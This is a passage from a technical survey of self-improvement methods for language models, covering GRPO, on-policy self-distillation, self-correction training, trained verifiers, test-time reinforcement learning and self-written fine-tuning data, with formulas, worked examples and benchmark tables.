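SPIN stops improving the model once its answers follow the same distribution as the human ones. Let g(y) be β log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)]. The loss averages −log σ(g(y) − g(y′)) over human answers y and model answers y′. If both come from the same distribution, the average difference is zero for any θ. Since −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss is at least −log σ(0) = log 2. The unchanged model already has that loss, so no update can lower it. The human data therefore limits how good SPIN can make the model, even when some of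 the model's answers are better than the human ones it has to imitate.

### Reinforcement learning from scores

GRPO, the method that trained R-Zero and SEC, comes from a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. In symbols, an answer i with reward r_i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation).

Suppose that two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

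| Group of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, six wrong | (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 | (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 |
| All wrong | none | 0 |

In the mixed group, the two correct answers each get an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones each get −0.58, so the advantages cancel out. When all eight answers are wrong, the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage 0, so the model learns nothing from the rewards.

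GRPO applies an answer's advantage A to all of its tokens. If ρ is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it, GRPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

usually minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, which limits how far the model moves on one batch.

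Without the clipping, the penalty and the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as the policy gradient behind ReST-EM. Subtracting the mean reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing that average direction, and it lets wrong answers contribute to the update. If two of eight answers are right, ReST-EM would train on those two and GRPO on all eight.

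Groups with equal rewards can become common. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on competition maths. Within 100 steps, more than half of the batches had no variation in reward, and performance stagnated. At its best checkpoint, the model averaged 37.7% on three maths tests, up from 37.1%. The model would probably have learned more from harder or better-matched problems.

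### A better-informed copy as the teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the same model plays student and teacher. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives context that helps with it. Earlier work on context distillation had the teacher write answers for the student to imitate. In three papers from January 2026, the student writes the answer and the teacher only scores it:

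1. The student answers the question.
2. The teacher receives the question, the extra context and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for every next token along that answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For a question x, context c and answer y, one version of the loss is

Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, c, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the answer up to token t. Gradients pass only through the student. Some versions swap the two distributions or use a symmetric measure of distance.

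| Method | Extra context for the teacher |
|---|---|
| OPSD, from Zhao, Xie and colleagues | A worked solution |
| SDPO, from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* | Feedback such as an error message, or a correct answer from the same group |
| SDFT, from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* | An expert's answer to the question |

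The loss is equivalent to giving each possible next token its own advantage,

log[ π(token | x, c, y_<t) / π_θ(token | x, y_<t) ].

If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 10%, the advantage is log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The teacher's probabilities differ from the student's only around the end of the range, so most other tokens are left alone, whereas GRPO would have penalised every token in the answer.

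SDPO beat GRPO in seven of ten comparisons after five hours of training. The comparisons covered four science subjects and tool use, each with two models. The largest gap was in chemistry, where Olmo 3 7B started at 22.8% and reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. GRPO did better in biology with both models. These tasks gave no written feedback, so the teacher's context was a correct answer from another of the student's attempts.

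On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the teacher also had error messages and failed tests, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Averaging SDPO's advantages into one number per answer, as in GRPO, lowered its score, but it still beat GRPO. The feedback therefore helped even without the token-by-token detail.

The results for OPSD are less consistent. Zhao, Xie and colleagues found that OPSD's best checkpoints matched or beat GRPO's at all three model sizes, but at step 100 OPSD was behind GRPO's best score for the two larger models. OPSD needed one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO needed eight of up to 16,000. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran both methods for 50 steps on the same maths problems in the same order.

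| Qwen3 model | Before | OPSD | GRPO | GPU-hours, OPSD | GPU-hours, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 38.0% | 37.1% | 0.7 | 114 |
| 4 billion | 62.3% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 1.1 | 172 |
| 8 billion | 64.1% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 2.2 | 280 |

OPSD used over 100 times less compute than GRPO, but it made the two larger models worse. GRPO barely changed them, so in this test neither method meaningfully improved models that were already good at maths.

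### Whether the context teaches anything

Several later experiments count against the natural explanation of OPSD, that the student absorbs the reasoning in the worked solution. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, found that solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones. Both kinds gave almost the same update for each token, differing mainly at the final answer.

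Part of the gain from OPSD comes from a difference in reasoning style between student and teacher. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, which produces long reasoning, and a non-thinking mode. Zhao, Xie and colleagues used a non-thinking student with a thinking teacher. When Li, Xue and colleagues repeated this set-up, average accuracy in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. It still reached 55.4% when the teacher didn't have the solutions. When student and teacher both used thinking mode, OPSD lowered accuracy to 50.7%.

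In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that OPSD can work by moving the student away from the teacher. This can happen because OPSD caps each token's contribution to the loss, q log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. The tokens that exceed the cap are the ones the teacher favours, and they provide no gradient because a contribution above the cap is constant.

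Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The teacher gives A 90% and B 10%, while the student gives them 60% and 40%. The cap removes A's term but not B's. He and colleagues show that training on the remaining term is equivalent to training towards a different target, in which a capped token gets the student's own probability multiplied by the teacher's total probability on capped tokens. For A, this is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The update therefore lowers A's probability from 60% towards 54%, even though the teacher gives it 90%.

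In their experiments, all in non-thinking mode, the uncapped loss made answers shorter and less accurate. The capped loss raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 26.3% to 49.6%, while its answers grew from 5,800 to 13,200 tokens. A method that pushed the student away from the teacher reached 73.8%. A milder loss of context, using solutions to unrelated problems, gave a similar 71.5%. However, Zhao, Xie and colleagues measured 75.8% for Qwen3-8B without this training in thinking mode, also on AIME 2024. Training seems mostly to have brought back long reasoning that the model could already do.

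This explanation does not apply to every kind of self-distillation. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, so longer reasoning cannot account for its advantage. On the programming problems, the student scored 48.3% when its teacher was given both error messages and correct answers, compared with 39.9% for error messages alone and 42.6% for correct answers alone.

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can move information from the context into the weights. They trained a model on questions about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining data ended. At first, the model could answer none of the test questions. After SDFT it answered 89% fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions that required combining the new facts, SDFT scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%. These facts had to come from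 the context, whereas a worked solution to a maths problem may add little for a model that can nearly solve it already.

### Learning from wrong answers without instability

ReST-EM can train on a problem only once the model has produced a correct answer to it. GRPO needs both correct and incorrect answers in the same group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight answers contains both with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is only 34% when p is 5%. DPO can use two wrong answers if a judge can tell which is less bad, but if the judge is wrong, DPO trains the model towards the worse answer. SPIN treats every answer from the model as the rejected one, even when it is correct.

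With self-distillation, a model can learn from a failed attempt if there is useful feedback on it. According to *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), this works less well on very hard problems because the teacher has to score answers that are mostly wrong from the start. The paper's method shows the model the extra context while it writes, which produces more right answers to learn from, and then corrects for the context being missing later.

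The teacher can also make training unstable. In SDPO, a teacher that always used the student's latest weights reached at most 36.1% on LiveCodeBench, and training eventually diverged. A teacher frozen at the starting weights reached 48.8%, and one whose weights slowly followed the student's reached 49.3%. SDPO also did worse than GRPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably because a model that small makes poor use of feedback in its prompt.

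*Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) describes one remedy, RLSD, in which a verifier determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and a teacher affects only how much each token's probability changes. A misleading teacher can therefore emphasise the wrong tokens, but it cannot reverse the update.

### Forgetting and loss of variety

Training on a new task can damage older skills. The risk is greater when the training text is unlike what the model would write, because fitting it takes larger changes. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on expert answers moved the model's output distribution 1.26 nats from where it started, measured by KL divergence, while the SDFT teacher's distribution was 0.68 nats from the same starting point. When they trained a model on three skills in turn, it lost each skill as it moved to the next under fine-tuning,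 but kept all three under SDFT. SDFT took about four times as long as fine-tuning.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) presents a theoretical model of reasoning as a choice among paths. In this model, fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero wherever they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation can preserve them.

Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after training Qwen3-8B on programming. The held-out average covers instruction following, general knowledge, difficult user requests and creative writing.

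| Training | LiveCodeBench | Held-out average | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |

All three methods caused some forgetting. The averages differ by only a point, but creative writing scores fell by about a third with fine-tuning and by a fifth with the other two.

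ReST-EM limits the damage by restarting from the original weights each round. When Singh and colleagues continued from the latest weights instead, the model did about as well on APPS but clearly worse on HumanEval, a programming test it had not trained for.

Training a model on its own answers can make it lose abilities it already had. Li, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen3-4B on maths, which raised its accuracy from 7.3% to 34.7%. Applying OPSD afterwards cut accuracy to 2.0%, and the share of answers in the required format fell from 89% to 3%. GRPO from the same starting point left accuracy at 33.7%.

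The variety of a model's solutions can shrink even when every accepted answer is correct. ReST-EM's expectation step in theory keeps all correct solutions in their original proportions, but a solution method that the model uses 1% of the time has a 72% chance (0.99³²) of not appearing among 32 samples. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the methods that were sampled, so the rare one may be even harder to find in the next round. GRPO can also miss rare solutions, because it can reward only what the model samples.

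The measured effects are milder than this might suggest, at least over a few rounds. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than before at every k tested, though the gap was usually widest at k = 1. SDFT's advantage over the original model stayed about the same up to k = 128. In SDPO, including the student's failed attempt alongside the feedback in the teacher's prompt lowered the entropy of the student's output from 0.38 to 0.23 and its accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. This happened because the teacher then tended to stick to the approach that had already failed.

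## Improving answers at inference and training on the improved answers

A model can give better answers without changing its weights by using more computation on each question. It can write many answers and pick one, or write one answer and revise it. Other methods update the weights on the test questions themselves. The answers from any of these methods can also be used as training data, so that the next model reaches the same answers with less computation.

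### Drawing many answers

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested repeated sampling by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem. It measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sampled answer, which is pass@k averaged over a test. The models are old now, but the gains were large.

| Model and test | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
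| Pythia 160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |

At the time, the best system that made a single attempt at SWE-bench Lite solved 43%.

Coverage c after k samples often followed

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Coverage then approaches 100%, but the last steps take far more samples than the first. Fitting the curve to the two SWE-bench Lite figures above gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, which predicts 27% coverage with five samples. The measured figure was 29.6%. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's inexpensive model cost $10.80 for the whole test, while single attempts with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%.

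High coverage can mislead when only the final answer counts. Many MATH problems have short numerical answers, and a tiny model that guesses 10,000 times will get some right by luck. Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because a working program is much harder to guess.

Higher coverage is also useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. Unit tests and proof checkers do this for code and formal proofs, but most maths problems have no such check. Drawing 10,000 samples per problem instead of 100 raised Llama 3 8B's coverage on MATH from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of three selection methods (voting, a reward model or both) rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

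Voting stops improving with more samples because the result settles on the model's most likely answer. With enough samples, a mistake that appears 20% of the time will outvote a correct answer that appears 1% of the time. A reward model could in principle find the rare correct answer, but it would have to rank that answer above every wrong one. When correct answers are this rare, even a small error rate can lead the reward model to accept more wrong answers than right ones.

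A better verifier would have correct, soundly reasoned answers to select. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found over 90% of it sound, even on problems that the model rarely solved. Automatic tests can be unreliable, though. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code, and for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems the tests rejected solutions known to be correct.

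### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

Sampling treats every attempt separately, whereas revision lets a model build on its earlier work. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model with three prompts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model reads the draft and writes feedback that names specific faults and how to fix them.
3. The model rewrites the draft, with all earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt.
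4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that the answer is good enough, up to a maximum of four times.

For example, the model might first write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. After receiving feedback that the loop is slow and that it could use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead, the model rewrites the program with the formula.

| GPT-4 on | First draft | After Self-Refine |
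|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Writing that must include 20–30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Specific feedback helped on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On maths, it judged that everything looked good for 94% of the problems, so its feedback gave the next step little to correct.

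*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that revision could make reasoning worse. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched an answer key. In the other, the model had to decide without a key whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised, no key |
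|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The last two columns differ because the answer key prevents the model from ever replacing a right answer. Using the key can also make guessing look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA questions have five choices, so a model that made two different guesses from the other four whenever its first answer was wrong would fix half of its mistakes. For GPT-3.5, that alone would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

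Without a key, let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

which is an improvement only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, where a is 95.5%, the model would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The better a model already is, the more reliable its judgement has to be for revision to help.

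The prompts also affected how often the models changed their answers. One round lowered Llama 2's GSM8K accuracy from 62.0% to 43.5% with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain.

These findings conflict less with Self-Refine than they seem to, because Self-Refine also barely improved maths. Its large gains came on tasks where a model can more easily detect what is missing, such as a required word. In the task of including 20–30 given concepts, part of the gain came from a first prompt that did not clearly ask for all of them. When Huang, Chen and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, compared with 61.1% after refinement when they repeated the original procedure. Refining the improved first attempt lowered the share to 75.1%.

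Revision can also be less accurate than other uses of the same computation. On GSM8K, having copies of a model debate each other gave 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses gave 88.2%.

### Training a model to correct itself

One way to teach a model to correct its answers is to collect successful corrections and fine-tune on them, as STaR does with reasoning. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and found two problems. The model learned to fix mistakes typical of the older model that had produced the data, which helped less with its own new mistakes. It also tended to give its best answer first and then leave it almost unchanged. Standard reinforcement learning over two attempts avoids the first problem but not the second, because a model can earn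 full reward in training without correcting anything.

Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first trains only the second attempt and holds the first close to the original model's behaviour. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it maximises the average of

r₂ − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the KL term applies to the first attempt. The model still makes its usual mistakes, so it has something to practise on. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. Apart from a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the total reward is

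r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

| First attempt, then second | Total reward | If α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 + α | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 − α | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

With α above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, the total reward is highest for a wrong answer followed by a right one, so training could in theory teach a model to get its first answer wrong. That does not seem to have happened, because first attempts also became more accurate.

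| MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a 15.6-point gain in self-correction. Before training, a second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points; after training with SCoRe, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. However, the trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% before training.

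Removing either part of the design lowered second-attempt accuracy, to 61.4% without the first stage and 62.6% without the bonus. Kumar and colleagues also used SCoRe to train a different Gemini model on programming problems from outside HumanEval. On HumanEval, that model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. SCoRe needs an answer key or unit tests during training, but the trained model does not need them to answer new questions. Kumar and colleagues trained the models for only one round of correction.

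### Training the verifier to find mistakes

SCoRe leaves the model to find its own mistakes. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) instead trained a separate verifier to give feedback. A generator writes a solution, and the verifier accepts it or rejects it with an explanation. The generator then revises the solution, for up to 20 rounds.

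An answer key can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where it went wrong. Finding the error is easier with a correct solution to compare against, and Wu and Raghunathan turned this into a training signal:

1. The generator attempts a training problem.
2. The verifier judges the attempt without seeing the reference solution.
3. A copy of the same model, with the reference solution in its prompt, gives its own probabilities for each token of that judgement.
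4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards the better-informed copy's, and a reinforcement learning term rewards correct verdicts.

This is on-policy self-distillation again, but the student learns to criticise solutions, not to write them. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

The tests used problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts ("hard") or in none of them ("hardest"). The table gives accuracy on science questions.

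| Model | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The gains were smaller on maths. On the hard problems, Qwen3-8B reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and fine-tuning on the better-informed copy's written judgements did not help.

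Training made the verifier's verdicts more reliable and its explanations more useful. The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed the same. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones. On hard maths problems, the untrained verifier's explanations then added 5.2 points compared with only stating that the solution was wrong, and the trained verifier's explanations added another 3.2 points.

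They next used the verifier while training the generator. They started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, let it revise its solutions using the verifier's feedback, and rewarded it for a correct final answer. They updated only the generator's weights. The next table shows results averaged over the hard and hardest maths problems.

| Generator | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
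|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Then trained to continue the first half of reference solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Then trained with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Then trained with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Additional ordinary reinforcement learning gave no gain. The improvement in first attempts is surprising, because the generator was trained to use feedback, which it doesn't have on a first attempt. One likely reason is that feedback leads to some correct solutions on problems where every unaided attempt would fail. Without those solutions, every answer in the group would get the same reward, and GRPO would have no training signal.

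The generator's own feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points of improvement in first attempts, without the trained verifier or any reference solutions, although final answers still determined the reward. The trained verifier made more difference over repeated revisions. These results come from a single round of training on an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Updating the weights on test questions

A model can also train on the questions it has to answer. *TTRL* ("test-time reinforcement learning"; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this without an answer key. The model answers each test question 64 times, and the majority vote becomes the pseudo-label, as in R-Zero. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those answers.

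| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The trained model can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote, because the labels improve as the model does. On AMC, another maths competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's individual answers after training were on average over 20 points more accurate than its majority vote before training.

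Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, that model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems and averaged 624 tokens on them. This suggests that before training it often failed to finish or to state its answer clearly.

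TTRL improved AIME scores even though only 37% of the labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, 92% of which were correct. Suppose that 64 answers include ten that say 12, four that say 15, which is correct, and 50 scattered mistakes. The label is the most common answer, 12, so the 50 scattered mistakes correctly receive no reward, and 78% of the rewards are correct. However, the only answers rewarded are wrong, and training pushes the model away from the correct one. A high share of correct rewards is therefore weak evidence that training helps on questions with wrong labels.

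When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples cannot correct the majority-vote label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for questions with two possible answers. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, for example, a vote over 65 samples is right only about 5% of the time, less often than a vote over nine. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can then gain votes from round to round, and uses tools to check the answers.

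### Models that write their own fine-tuning data

TTRL uses a fixed training recipe. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write part of the recipe. Their method, SEAL, has the model produce a "self-edit", which contains training data, settings such as the learning rate, or both. It consists of one loop inside another:

1. The model reads new material, such as a passage of text, and writes several self-edits.
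2. In the inner loop, each self-edit fine-tunes a separate copy of the model.
3. Each copy takes a test on the material without seeing it.
4. In the outer loop, the original model trains on the self-edits that produced the best results, using ReST-EM.

The reward therefore measures how useful the data is for training, not how good it looks. The table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about passages that were no longer in its context.

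| Fine-tuning data | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and implications written by the model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the model's ability to answer questions. Training on restatements of the content helped a good deal, and two rounds of SEAL made the small model's restatements slightly more useful than those of the much stronger GPT-4.1.

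The updates can also be temporary. On puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, a one-billion-parameter model chose how to transform each puzzle's few worked examples and how to train on them, and then adapted to that puzzle. With SEAL, 72.5% of these choices, called self-edits, led to the right answer, compared with 20% before the model had learned to write them. The test used only eight puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings, and five self-edits for each.

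SEAL needs a lot of compute because every reward requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the copies ran one after another. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for its training passages. When the updates were permanent, the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

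*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure that a system uses to change itself, which could include changing the software around the model. In practice, both studies limit self-edits to training data and settings.

### Turning search into training data

A model can be trained on answers found through a compute-intensive search. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to find a correct answer, or 100 attempts when p is 1%. If training on the answers it finds raises p to 10%, the next model needs only ten attempts on average and can use the remaining compute on harder problems. Filtered self-training methods such as ReST-EM already work this way, and a more thorough search can supply answers that simple sampling would rarely find.

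*Neural Thickets* (2026) measures how much of the benefit of a search training can retain. Its method, RandOpt, combines the answers of 50 variants of a model. This is accurate but requires running all 50, so the paper fine-tuned a single model on the variants' answers to difficult training questions.

| GSM8K accuracy | Original model | 50 variants | Single model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
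| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 58.8% | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 79.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% |

The smaller model kept about 91% of the gain and the larger one about 62%, while running one model instead of 50.

The same idea applies when candidates are expensive to test. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a search generates many candidates in areas such as antibody and drug design, and a statistical model estimates which are most worth trying. A language model then trains on the selected candidates, along with written reasons for choosing them, so it can generate good ones with much less search.

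A search can also reveal more efficient ways to reach an answer. *Search-E1* (2026) trains a model that looks up information before answering. For each question, the method uses the successful attempt with the fewest searches as the example for self-distillation. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this gave an average score of 0.440, compared with 0.429 when it used the successful attempt with the most searches. The difference is small, but the shorter examples used about half as many searches.

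In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), raising the number of candidate programs per problem to 32 improved the next model's accuracy on APPS by 2.4 points, but sampling more candidates did not make up for a less strict check. In another test, the strict check accepted only 73 of 888 candidates, while a looser one accepted 887, so a model must generate about 12 times as many candidates under the strict check to get the same amount of training data.

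## How the four stages affect one another

A stricter check at the selection stage increases the work at the acquisition stage, because the model has to generate more candidates to fill the same training set. Most changes to one stage affect others in this way, and a setting that suits one stage can leave the next with too little data or the wrong kind.

### A training set full of easy problems

Suppose a model practises on 3,000 problems in three equal groups. It solves the easy ones 90% of the time, the medium ones 30% and the hard ones 1%. It attempts every problem eight times, and a filter with a perfect answer key keeps only the right answers for training. The 24,000 attempts yield 7,200 right answers to easy problems, 2,400 to medium ones and 80 to hard ones. Hard problems are a third of the practice set but only 0.8% of the training set.

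Those 80 answers come from about 77 problems, because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The other 923 hard problems yield no right answers. The next table shows how several changes affect the expected number of right answers.

| Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every right answer | 7,200 | 2,400 | 80 | 0.8% |
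| Keep at most two per problem | 2,000 | 1,687 | 80 | 2.1% |
| Attempt each hard problem 64 times | 7,200 | 2,400 | 640 | 6.3% |
| Both of these changes | 2,000 | 1,687 | 609 | 14.2% |
| Keep only problems solved two to six times in eight | 1,078 | 2,193 | 5 | 0.2% |

The cap needs no extra computation, but it discards 61% of the right answers and adds no new ones for hard problems. Even a cap of one answer per problem would raise the hard group's share only to 3.8%. Extra sampling adds new material, reaching about 474 of the 1,000 hard problems, but it increases total attempts from 24,000 to 80,000. The middle difficulty band works as intended for the medium group, which now supplies two thirds of the data, but it removes nearly all the hard problems. It also lets in about 187 easy ones, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solve rate.

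An imperfect verifier may change the best choice. The verifier described earlier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With eight attempts per problem, about 14% of the answers it accepts are wrong. With 64 attempts at each hard problem, that share rises to 43%, because most of the extra attempts fail and the verifier accepts a tenth of the failures. Extra sampling that looks sensible with an answer key could therefore do harm with a weak verifier.

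Training can then widen the imbalance. Suppose a round raises the solve rates of the easy and medium groups to 95% and 50% but leaves the hard group at 1%. The next eight attempts at each problem yield 7,600, 4,000 and 80 right answers, and the hard group's share falls to 0.7%. The share would have grown if the hard group's solve rate had risen above about 1.2%, but a model that has seen hardly any solutions to hard problems may not improve even that much.

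### The Matthew effect

In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) measured this imbalance in models that reason about images and text. They call it the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the rich getting richer. Their five-round loop works like STaR without hints, except that the model answers each of about 8,000 maths problems several times.

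Although the original data was balanced across five difficulty levels, the easiest level made up 51.1% of the accepted answers and the hardest almost disappeared. From round to round, problems that the model always solved took up more of the training set, displacing those it solved one time in four. Answers to the hardest problems also shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, and by the fifth round they were the shortest of any level. The answer key checks only the final result, so it cannot detect this.

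Drawing more samples did not solve the problem. Using 16 samples per problem instead of four raised the score by 3.9 points in the first round, but by the fifth round it lowered the score by 0.4 points. Guo and colleagues therefore tried four ways to rebalance the training set. The table shows the average score on three tests after five rounds.

| Change to the loop | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 samples | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 samples | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 samples | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 samples |
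|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| At most four right answers per problem | 41.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| Right answers repeated until all solved problems appear equally often | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Extra attempts at problems the model often fails | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
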